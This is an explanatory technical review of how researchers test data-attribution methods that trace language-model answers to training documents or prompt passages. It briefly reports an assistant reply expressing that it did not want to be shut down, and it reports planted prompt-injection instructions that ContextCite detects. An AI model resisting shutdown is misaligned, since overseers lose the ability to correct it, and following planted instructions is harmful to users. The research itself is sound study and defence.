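The worst configuration error concerns the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, which moves each weight by the step size times its gradient. Nearly all modern language models use AdamW instead. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient $g_t$ and another of its square:

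$$m_t = m_{t-1} + a\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + b\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

The small constants $a$ and $b$ set how quickly the averages follow new gradients. Apart from some small corrections, AdamW then moves the weight by $-\eta\, m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate.

The division changes which weights a document affects most. Suppose a document's gradient is 1 for one weight and 0.01 for another, and each value is typical for its weight. Plain gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, but AdamW moves them about equally. If the answer depends on the second weight, a formula built for plain gradient descent will greatly underestimate the document's influence. The running averages also carry the document's gradient into later updates. Because $v_t$ contains squared gradients, removing one document also changes how far other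 documents move the weights.

The correction, AdamW-influence, tracks how a removal affects the weights and both of AdamW's averages together, from the affected update to the end of training. This takes about three times the memory and computation of the older formula. For large models, the method computes scores on several random subsets of the weights and averages the results. Random projection, the more common approach, would mix weights that AdamW scales separately.

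The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for some of the models. The tests removed 50 examples, one at a time, from each language model's training data and 200 from the image classifier's.

| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
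| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

AdamW-influence does better in every row, but relative gains can mislead, because the scores in the first row still predict almost nothing even after a sixfold improvement.

Most of the remaining error comes from using a linear approximation for each update. This error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps move further from where the approximation is accurate, and with the number of updates after the document, because errors accumulate. On the digit classifiers, the ranking was nearly perfect for examples used in the last few updates, even at high learning rates. Scores are therefore more reliable for documents seen late in training than for those seen early.

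Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of this error for each example without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors on two small image classifiers. If that holds for language models, researchers could use the formula to identify which attribution scores are doubtful.

Even a perfect score on this test would not show what the model would have answered if it had never seen a passage. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same data three times, and the test covers only the effect of removing the passage from one update.

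### Differentiating the whole training run

*MAGIC* estimates the effect of removing an example from every update that used it. The method gives each training example a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. The trained model's loss on the query is a function of these weights, and MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the loss with respect to each weight at the point where they all equal 1. To predict the loss of a model trained without a set of examples, it subtracts their derivatives from the original loss.

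The calculation runs backwards through training:

1. Find how the query's loss responds to small changes in the final model.
2. Go back one update and find how the loss responds to the data weights of the examples in that batch.
3. Work out how the loss responds to the state of the model and optimizer before that update.
4. Repeat until the start of training, then add up the results for each example.

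Because the optimizer's running averages are part of the state, the method handles Adam-type training without a separate derivation.

As a small example, suppose training fits one number, $\theta$, starting from 0, first to a data point of 10 and then to a data point of 2. With a step size of 0.5 and half the squared distance as the loss, each update moves $\theta$ halfway to the data point, from 0 to 5 and then to 3.5. For simplicity, we look at the final value of $\theta$ instead of a query's loss.

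The last update moved $\theta$ by $-1.5$, so the derivative for the 2 is $-1.5$. The 10 had moved $\theta$ by 5, and the last update halves any earlier change in $\theta$, so the derivative for the 10 is 2.5.

| Removed | Predicted final value | Actual final value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0 |

The predictions for single removals are exact here, but the prediction for removing both is far off. The effect of the 2 on $\theta$ depends on the value of $\theta$, which the 10 also changes, and adding up separate derivatives cannot account for that.

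MAGIC's results on real networks are similar. For a small image classifier, its linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.96 when 1% of the training data was removed, compared with 0.25 for the older methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The scores fall as the tests remove more data, up to 20%. MAGIC also gets the size of the changes about right, which the LDS doesn't measure. TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom, who developed MAGIC, had to rescale them to plot them beside the true losses.

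These results depend on repeating the original run exactly, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. They also require training to be "smooth", meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred updates as the starting point, but then the method cannot attribute anything to the data used in those updates. A developer who wants this kind of attribution may therefore have to plan for it before training.

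The greatest obstacle to using MAGIC is that each query needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model did. For a single query on the image classifier, this took 15 minutes, far less time than TRAK or EK-FAC needed. But those methods can reuse most of their computation for later queries, while MAGIC's computation doubles when the number of queries doubles. A company could not run it for every answer a large model gives.

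### Sharing one replay among many queries

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation required by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass for the sum of two queries' losses returns the sum of their influence scores, which is difficult to separate into a score for each query.

Suppose two training documents have influences of 3 and 1 on one query, and 6 and 2 on another. A backward pass on the sum of the two queries returns 9 for the first document and 3 for the second. Each query's scores are a multiple of this result, so an extra calculation that runs forwards through training and takes little compute can recover them exactly. If the second query's influences are 1 and 3 instead, the pass returns 4 and 4. The best estimate for each query is then 2 and 2, which loses the difference between the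 documents.

When there are many queries, the method runs a limited number of passes, each on a different combination of queries, and estimates each query's scores as the closest mixture of the results. Chen and colleagues give two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to minimize the total error in reconstructing the whole table of influences, while SPELL gives every query equal importance.

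In tests that removed 1% of the data, full MAGIC used 500 backward passes for 500 queries and had an LDS of 0.91 on an image classifier and 0.995 on a language model with 92 million parameters. With a tenth as many passes, SPELL scored 0.34 and 0.39, less than half of MAGIC's scores. With 100 passes, it scored 0.45 and 0.55. SPELL beat the alternatives that Chen and colleagues could compute on the same compute budget.

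With 100 passes on the image classifier, MAGE's relative error for the whole table was 0.16, against 0.78 for SPELL, yet MAGE's LDS was lower than SPELL's, at 0.34. A few queries with very large influences dominate the total error. A method can reproduce those influences well and still rank the sources of most other answers poorly, which matters for anyone who wants to explain individual answers.

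### Retraining is random too

All these tests fix the randomness in training, but ordinary retraining does not. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat training as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, which the dataset determines. They define a document's influence as the change in that distribution that results from removing the document.

This gives another explanation for the early failures. In their words, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose removing a document raises the average loss on an answer by 0.01, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between one run with the document and one without it then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is 14 times the effect. Averaging about 800 runs of each kind would reduce that to 0.005, half the size of the effect.

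But noise can't explain all of the failures. Deng and colleagues replayed training with the same batches and found that correcting the formula to account for the optimizer nearly doubled the correlation for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate, so that part of the error came from the formula. MAGIC's tests also held randomness fixed, and the older methods still did badly. That comparison is a little less clear, because TRAK was designed to predict an average over models rather than the behaviour of one particular model.

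Which documents count as influential also depends on whether we compare average predictions or their whole distribution across training runs. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal shifted the average prediction most. Removing a different point barely moved the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. The usual LDS compares averages, so finding the second point would do little to raise a method's score. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest versions of the score that compare the spread or the whole distribution. On a digit classifier, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variation between runs, and retraining without those examples did reduce it.

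The same paper justifies influence functions without assuming, as the textbook derivation does, that the loss has a single minimum. If training runs long enough with suitably shrinking steps and settles in a local minimum, the effect computed by differentiating through the run approaches the value given by the influence formula at that minimum. Any remaining difference lies in directions where the loss is flat. In a regression task with a small network, the correlation between the two rose to about 90% late in training.

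This explains why the formula can work on networks that break its original assumptions. The result doesn't cover weights that settle at a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. There, the effect of even a tiny change in the data can grow without bound.

### When the model helps produce its own training data

In the cases so far, removing a document has left the rest of the training data unchanged. This is not the case when a model learns from its own output, as in reinforcement learning, where the model generates responses and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Changing one early example changes the responses the model generates next, and therefore the data it later learns from.

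In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) distinguishes two experiments that are identical for a fixed dataset. In a replay, the altered model trains on the data the original run recorded, while in what Rege calls an intervention, it collects new data after the alteration.

Rege illustrates the setting with a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A always gives a reward of 1, option B always gives 0, and the learner starts with a 0.5 probability of choosing A. After each reward, it adds 0.5 divided by the probability of its choice to the log-odds of choosing that option again. If it chooses A in the first round, the probability of A rises to 0.73. If it then chooses A again, the probability rises to 0.84.

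Now cancel the learning from the first round:

- In a replay, the record still contains a second choice of A. The final probability is 0.73 instead of 0.84, a fall of 0.11.
- In an intervention, the learner enters the second round with a probability of only 0.5, so it is less likely to choose A and learn from the reward. Averaged over what might happen in that round, the final probability falls from 0.81 to 0.62, or by about 0.20.

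The replay captures little more than half of the effect in this case, and Rege also constructs an example in which the two effects have opposite signs. Rege proves that even the result of every possible replay, together with the probability of each future in the original run, is not always enough to determine the effect of an intervention.

An analyst can recover the effect by reweighting the recorded data to match what the altered learner would probably have collected. This requires that the learner influences future data only through its choices, that the probabilities of those choices are known, and that the original run had some chance of making every choice the altered learner might make. The second condition is realistic for a language model, because its probabilities for its own responses are available. The first fails if the model also changes its surroundings in unknown ways, for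 example by leading users to ask different questions.

### How close these tests come to deployed models

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the retraining tests to OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it and two smaller models, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 512 sequences of 128 tokens from Wikipedia. They then replayed each run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time, and measured the change in loss on 64 other sequences.

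On GPT-2, AdamW-influence had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects, and MAGIC had 0.833 but took longer. These correlations are for removing single sequences, so they aren't comparable with the LDS values above. Using a larger random subset of the weights improved AdamW-influence on all three models but took two to three times as long.

OLMo-3-7B is a fairly large model, but this training run was very short, with 16 updates on batches of 32 sequences, or about 65,000 tokens in total. The corpus that Chang and colleagues searched with TrackStar has 160 billion tokens, more than two million times as many. Errors accumulate with every later update, so good predictions over 16 updates are weak evidence that predictions would be good for a document that a model read early in pretraining.

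The test of MAGIC on Gemma-2B covered a much longer run, but it used LoRA, which adjusted only a small set of added weights. Pretraining adjusts all the weights over a far longer run, and none of these studies repeats the pretraining of a large language model to check its predictions. Liu and colleagues also computed attribution scores for a model with 110 billion parameters, but they measured the speed of their software, not the accuracy of the scores.

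The evidence is best for fine-tuning, because a developer who keeps the starting weights, the batches and their order can leave out a few examples, repeat the run and see whether the scores predicted how the model changed. For a pretraining document, the same check would require repeating most of the original training, and a user who has only the finished model cannot do it.

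## Do the top-ranked training documents contain what the answer needed?

Reading the documents that a method ranks highest is a simpler check than retraining. If a model's answer is that Carleton College is in the United States, we expect to find text about Carleton College near the top of the list, but often it isn't there. Either the method missed the documents from which the model learned the fact, or the model got the answer from something else.

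### Fact tracing and word search

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) called this kind of test fact tracing, where the task is to find the training examples that taught a model to make a particular factual statement. Their benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, uses Wikipedia abstracts labelled with the facts they state. Park and colleagues, who also used it, describe fine-tuning a model on the abstracts, picking facts it learned only during fine-tuning, and checking whether an attribution method ranks the abstracts that state each fact above the others.

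The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the query words they contain. Rare words earn more points, so "Carleton" counts for far more than "country". BM25 doesn't use the model, yet it was more precise than both families of methods that Akyürek and colleagues tested, one using gradients and the other comparing the model's internal representations of texts. One obstacle they identified is gradient saturation, in which text the model has already learned produces small gradients.

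Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the whole pretraining corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model, using 5,415 facts. They measured retrieval with the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first document that states each fact. A fact first stated in the second-ranked document scores 0.5. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one step on a retrieved document and recorded how much more probable the correct answer became. They called this a tail-patch test and averaged the change over each method's top ten documents.

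| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting document in the top ten | Tail-patch change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (compares texts by meaning) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good at finding documents that stated the fact, but TrackStar's documents had more effect on the model's answer. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

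The tail-patch test trains a finished model for one more step on a document, so it may show little effect for a sentence from which the model learned a fact early in training. A small change therefore doesn't show that the sentence was unimportant. The test is also close to what TrackStar's scores predict, because TrackStar chooses documents by their gradients at the same final weights. But this can't fully explain TrackStar's lead. In theory, the plain gradient dot product should predict the effect of a single training step at least as well, yet it did very badly because long, irrelevant documents with large gradients filled its lists.

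The result also depends on the setting. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text and attributed whole sentences it wrote. One training step on BM25's top ten passages changed a sentence's probability by 57% on average. TrackStar's top ten changed it by 8.9%, hardly more than the 8.8% for random passages. The two tests differ, because Berdoz and colleagues counted falls in probability as well as rises and left out TrackStar's correction for what the queries have in common.

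The number of competing documents also matters, so a method that does well in a small test may be useless on a real corpus. In Chang and colleagues' replication, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each fact came with 300 distracting sentences, and 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences.

### Matching the exact wording

OLMoTrace, which finds word-for-word matches between an answer and the training data, doesn't use the model's weights either. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text starting there. The tool looks up a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the index left to search, which takes only about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear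 in the corpus, retrieves documents containing them and ranks these with BM25. Liu and colleagues built it to cover all the training data of three open models, including the examples used after pretraining.

A match shows only that the wording was in the training data, perhaps in thousands of documents. A missing match shows even less, because a small edit can prevent a match. If someone copies code and renames its variables, each new name interrupts the matching text. In the code study, OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was about 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method's.

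Matches may also fall outside the part of an answer that a user most wants explained. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to moral questions. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The decision's share was bound to be small because a decision takes few words, but overlap with training text was also low overall.

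### What influential documents contain

Chang and colleagues found that many of TrackStar's top ten documents were related to the fact but didn't state it. For facts that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40% of the documents stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the two names in the fact. For the correct answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top document was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the person's name. For a question about a Dutch man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Some results were unrelated to the fact, such as a podcast about the film character Happy Gilmore for the answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit.

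Reading the top documents can also show that an apparent error isn't one. Among 1,592 questions that the model got wrong according to the benchmark, 28.5% had a top-ten document supporting the model's answer. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the benchmark's answer was "comedian".

As models grew and trained for longer, more of TrackStar's top documents stated the fact. Grosse and colleagues also saw a change with model size when they studied an assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 texts shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning, including one about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. The top texts for a 52-billion-parameter model shared a theme with the reply. In one, a spaceship's computer called Hal asks the crew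 why they have to leave, and in another, a man dying of thirst in a desert meets a snake.

These texts don't support any claim in the reply, so a search for evidence would not return them. Grosse and colleagues found that a few texts score far higher than the rest, but that the total influence is spread over a great many. A list of the top ten may therefore leave out most of what shaped the answer. The scores also fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order, so a document that names a city and then its country may get almost no credit for an answer that names the country first.

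A document can help a model produce an answer without stating it, and this is clearest in arithmetic. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, then searched the top 500 documents for the answers. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They found answers to mathematical questions only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

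The top documents for the mathematical questions often showed a method. For the 20 questions that asked for the slope of a line between two points, code or formulas for calculating slopes appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in $y$ by the difference in $x$. A document that strongly influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. This didn't generally happen for factual questions, or for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning.

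The 55% and 30% figures are harder to interpret. The models answered half of the factual questions wrongly, and a document with the right answer is unlikely to have caused a wrong one. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training data, so the document from which a model learned a fact may not have been among them. The larger model was also asked more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, and Ruis and colleagues think this explains its lower figure.

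Sampling could also undermine the finding about reasoning, because the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed, as Ruis and colleagues acknowledge. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that ranked below the top 500. It would also be strange for a model to depend on rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

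### Training with and without a fact

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to test whether attribution methods find the text that a model needed. They used small GPT-2 models, the largest trained on 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, they trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. If only the first model learned the property, the deleted sentences were needed, and an attribution method should rank them highly.

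They tested learning with pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, such as "There are few cars" and the ungrammatical "There are all cars". A model had learned the property if it gave the correct sentence $s^+$ a higher probability than the incorrect one $s^-$. They then ranked each training sentence $z$ by the difference in its influence on the two:

$$\Delta \mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^-)$$

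The subtraction removes any influence that comes from words the two sentences share. The table shows the proportion of top-ten sentences that had the property, taking the highest result among three methods: gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC.

| Property | Example | Best precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% |
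| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% |
| Facts, public-domain corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% |

Many of the other grammatical examples were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". BM25 found reflexive pronouns every time, since it only needs to match a word like "himself".

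For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest named only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% named both. Many of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

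Deleting the sentences about a fact had a surprisingly small effect on accuracy. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that named both of the fact's entities. They also removed sentences that named only one of the entities if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. For facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the corpus, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for the public-domain corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia.

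Many more individual facts changed than these averages suggest. On the public-domain corpus, the full model knew about 113 of the 601 facts. The filtered model failed on 52 of these, so it must have gained about 30 others to reach 15.1%. On Wikipedia, the full model knew about 660 facts, and the filtered model lost 261 and gained about 158. Some gains came from removing a competing answer. For example, after the sentences about Warsaw were removed, "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Other changes may be due to chance, since the study trained only one pair of models for each corpus.

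The models lost 40% to 46% of the facts they had previously recalled, but still recalled the rest without the sentences that seemed to be their source. The remaining mentions of a common entity may have been enough for a correct guess, or the filter may have missed some ways of writing a name.

The precision figures for facts cover only facts that the filtered model lost, so the deleted text probably mattered for them. But a sentence counts as correct only if it names both entities, and the filter also deleted sentences that named just one of the rarer entities. The model may therefore have needed some of the sentences counted as misses, so 35% and 26% may be too low.

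### Invented facts and a muted signal

Yu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in October 2026 by inventing the facts. Their benchmark, CATT, fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about made-up functions that always return the same made-up token and made-up rules for sorting objects into two queues. Because the facts are invented, the model could only have learned them from the documents that state them. If $N$ documents state a fact, the score is the share of them that a method places in its top $N$.

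Repetition lowered this score for most gradient methods. As the number of documents about each function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Each document may matter less when 49 others cover the same function, but it should still matter more than a document about a different function.

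Yu and colleagues also added look-alike documents, which had the same wording as the test question and the same answer token but were about a different function. These reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero, no matter how many documents stated each fact. On the sorting rules, which had no look-alikes, no gradient method scored above 0.32. BM25 did well throughout, because every function had a unique name and every rule used its own set of words.

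Part of the problem is the factor of $1-p$ that shrinks the gradients of confidently predicted tokens. A short derivation shows where it comes from. To predict the next token, a model gives each possible token $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If $y$ is the token that actually comes next, the usual loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

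Its derivative is $p_y - 1$ for the correct token's score and $p_i$ for every other token's. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds:

$$L' = -\log \frac{p_y}{1 - p_y} = -z_y + \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}$$

Here the derivative is $-1$ for the correct token and $p_i/(1 - p_y)$ for every other token. Multiplying these by $1 - p_y$ gives the derivatives of the usual loss. The same factor carries over to the gradient with respect to the model's weights:

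$$\nabla L = (1 - p_y)\, \nabla L'$$

Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, and the first is correct. The usual derivatives are $-0.02$, 0.015 and 0.005, while the log-odds derivatives are $-1$, 0.75 and 0.25. Both sets point in the same direction, but the usual derivatives are 50 times smaller.

In one document about a sorting rule, the names of the objects scored highest under the usual loss, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds, the words naming the correct queue scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

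A second change was to average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, so that many irrelevant words don't dilute the effect of a few important ones. The table shows how both changes affected the gradient dot product's recall in a test with look-alikes and 50 documents per function.

| Tokens included | Usual loss | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ten highest-scoring | 0.30 | 1.00 |

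Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

The gains were smaller for real facts. On FTRACE-TREX, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked abstracts, retrained the model and measured how much factual accuracy dropped. A larger drop means the method had found documents the model needed. Using the log-odds raised the drop for TRAK from 8% to 40%. Using both changes raised it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product. Most of the increase came from the new loss, since keeping only ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction. All these tests use fine-tuning, and the answers in CATT are a single token long, so it isn't clear how much the changes would help with a long answer or a pretraining corpus.

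### When word search loses its advantage

BM25 does well when documents share distinctive words with the question. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argued in *DATE-LM* that earlier fact-tracing tests therefore favoured it. They replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft. This created false facts and left the documents with fewer words in common with the question.

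BM25 recovered 24% to 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, depending on the model, while the best gradient method recovered 50% to 63%. The advantage was less clear in how high the first supporting document ranked. On the smallest model, BM25's mean reciprocal rank was 0.771, about the same as most gradient methods. On the largest model, comparing internal representations did as well as the best gradient method on recall (0.625 against 0.626), while the plain gradient dot product did worse than BM25.

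Similarity can also mislead gradient methods, though it is often similarity of style. Jiao and colleagues also tested whether methods could find unsafe examples hidden in fine-tuning data. They added safe refusals of harmful requests, which look much like the unsafe examples. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the score of one gradient method, LESS, fell from 0.627 to 0.372. The score of a language model trained to recognise unsafe text fell only from 0.782 to 0.766. No method was best on every task in the benchmark.

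### Did the method fail, or was the document not the cause?

A document that states the fact can be missing from the top ranks because the method failed or because the model didn't need that document. In CATT, the method failed, since the documents were the only source of the facts and a different loss brought many of them back to the top. In the GPT-2 experiments, more than half of the known facts survived the removal of the sentences that stated them, so a method that ranked other text higher may have been correct for those facts.

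A fact's frequency in the corpus gives some indication of which explanation applies. If saturation hides the documents that state a fact, it should hide them most for facts the model learned early and well. Chang and colleagues found that fewer of the top documents stated the fact when it appeared more than 10,000 times in the corpus. This is only weak support for saturation, because some of those "facts" were artifacts of how the benchmark was built, such as a question about which country "City" is in.

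For a large pretrained model, a document's absence from the top ranks is weak evidence that the model didn't learn from it. A BM25 search can show whether the corpus contained the fact, but only retraining without that fact can show whether the model needed it. There is stronger evidence that something else shaped the answer when the top-ranked documents have something useful in common, as the slope formulas did, than when they look like noise.

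### Different methods, different documents

Which documents rank highest depends heavily on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, and shared words. Methods from different families mostly ranked the documents very differently, and the pattern of disagreement was similar across models.

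Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, it passed 65% only for shared words and text embeddings. High accuracy doesn't mean that two methods agree, because the test fits a separate rule for each answer, and that rule can reverse a ranking.

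Some of the disagreement comes from what the methods measure influence on. A standard influence function measures a training document's effect on the exact words of an answer, which may not be what the user cares about. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose reply gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Influence functions linked the reply to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

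Their alternative replaces the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of a concept inside the model. They represent a concept such as "evil" as a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations and measure how strongly the model's activations on a text $x$ point that way, written $f_v(x)$. The influence of a training document $z$ is then

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

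For the revenge reply, this pointed to training data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Kowal and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring examples from four fine-tuning datasets and retrained the model. Removing the examples chosen for the concept reduced harmful behaviour more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. The method only works if someone can name the relevant concept in advance and find a direction for it, which is easier for "evil" than for a fact such as the date a library opened.

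Because there are many attribution methods and they rarely agree, someone who wants to claim that a document did or didn't influence a model can look for a method that supports the claim. Schoenegger and Roth warn about this risk and suggest that combining methods from different families could give a fuller picture than any single method.

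## What does removing passages from the prompt reveal?

A passage in the prompt is much easier to test than a training document. A tester can delete the passage and measure how probable the original answer is with the shorter prompt. A single pass over the shorter prompt and the original answer gives the probability of every token in that answer, without generating a new one.

Leave-one-out removal needs one pass for the full prompt and one for each source, so it is slow when the sources are the sentences of a long article. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles that have 166 sentences on average and up to 872.

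### Fitting scores to random deletions

ContextCite needs far fewer passes because it deletes many sentences at once:

1. Draw random subsets of the sentences, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each subset, measure the probability $p$ of the original answer and convert it to log-odds.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present.
4. Use each sentence's coefficient as its score.

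The linear model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is its score. Log-odds suit a sum better than probabilities do, because they have no upper or lower limit.

Suppose the question is which city Ana works in, and the prompt contains three sentences: (A) "Ana works at the aquarium", (B) "The aquarium is in Lisbon" and (C) "Ana likes chess". The model answers "Lisbon". A tester measures the probability of that answer with four subsets:

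| Sentences kept | Probability of "Lisbon" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| A | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.015 | −4.2 |

These subsets are balanced, so each coefficient is the average log-odds with the sentence minus the average without it. For A, that is $0 - (-2.1) = 2.1$. The same calculation gives 4.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The fitted model can also predict the effects of deletions the tester never ran. Deleting only A should lower the probability from 0.90 to about 0.53, and deleting only B should lower it to about 0.11.

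ContextCite fits the model with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets weak ones to exactly zero. In this example, a penalty that takes 0.2 off each coefficient leaves scores of 1.9, 4.1 and 0.

The penalty helps because most statements depend on only a few sentences. If $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of subsets needed grows roughly with $k \log d$, so a much longer prompt needs only a few more subsets. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. Attribution with 32 subsets still takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the answer, although the passes can run in parallel and can be reused for every statement in the answer.

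When a hidden instruction changes an answer, the cause is known, so an attribution method can be checked against it. For one type of attack on Llama 3 8B, ContextCite scored the planted instruction highest in 90 of the 91 cases where the attack worked. On 20 handwritten attacks against a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, it did so 90% of the time. In one miss, the planted instruction had only added a false detail about a pool player to an answer that otherwise came from the article.

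### Speeding up leave-one-out

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept leave-one-out as the goal and looked for ways to approximate it quickly.

A language model's calculations for a token depend only on the tokens before it, so deleting the tenth passage doesn't affect the results for the first nine. Storing and reusing those results avoids about half the computation in theory, and made the calculation 1.6 times as fast in practice.

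AttriBoT can also delete whole paragraphs one at a time, keep the highest-scoring ones, and test single sentences only within those. For ten paragraphs of five sentences each, exact leave-one-out takes 51 passes. Keeping the top two paragraphs reduces this to 22, half of them on a much shorter prompt. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between them was 0.97 on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents.

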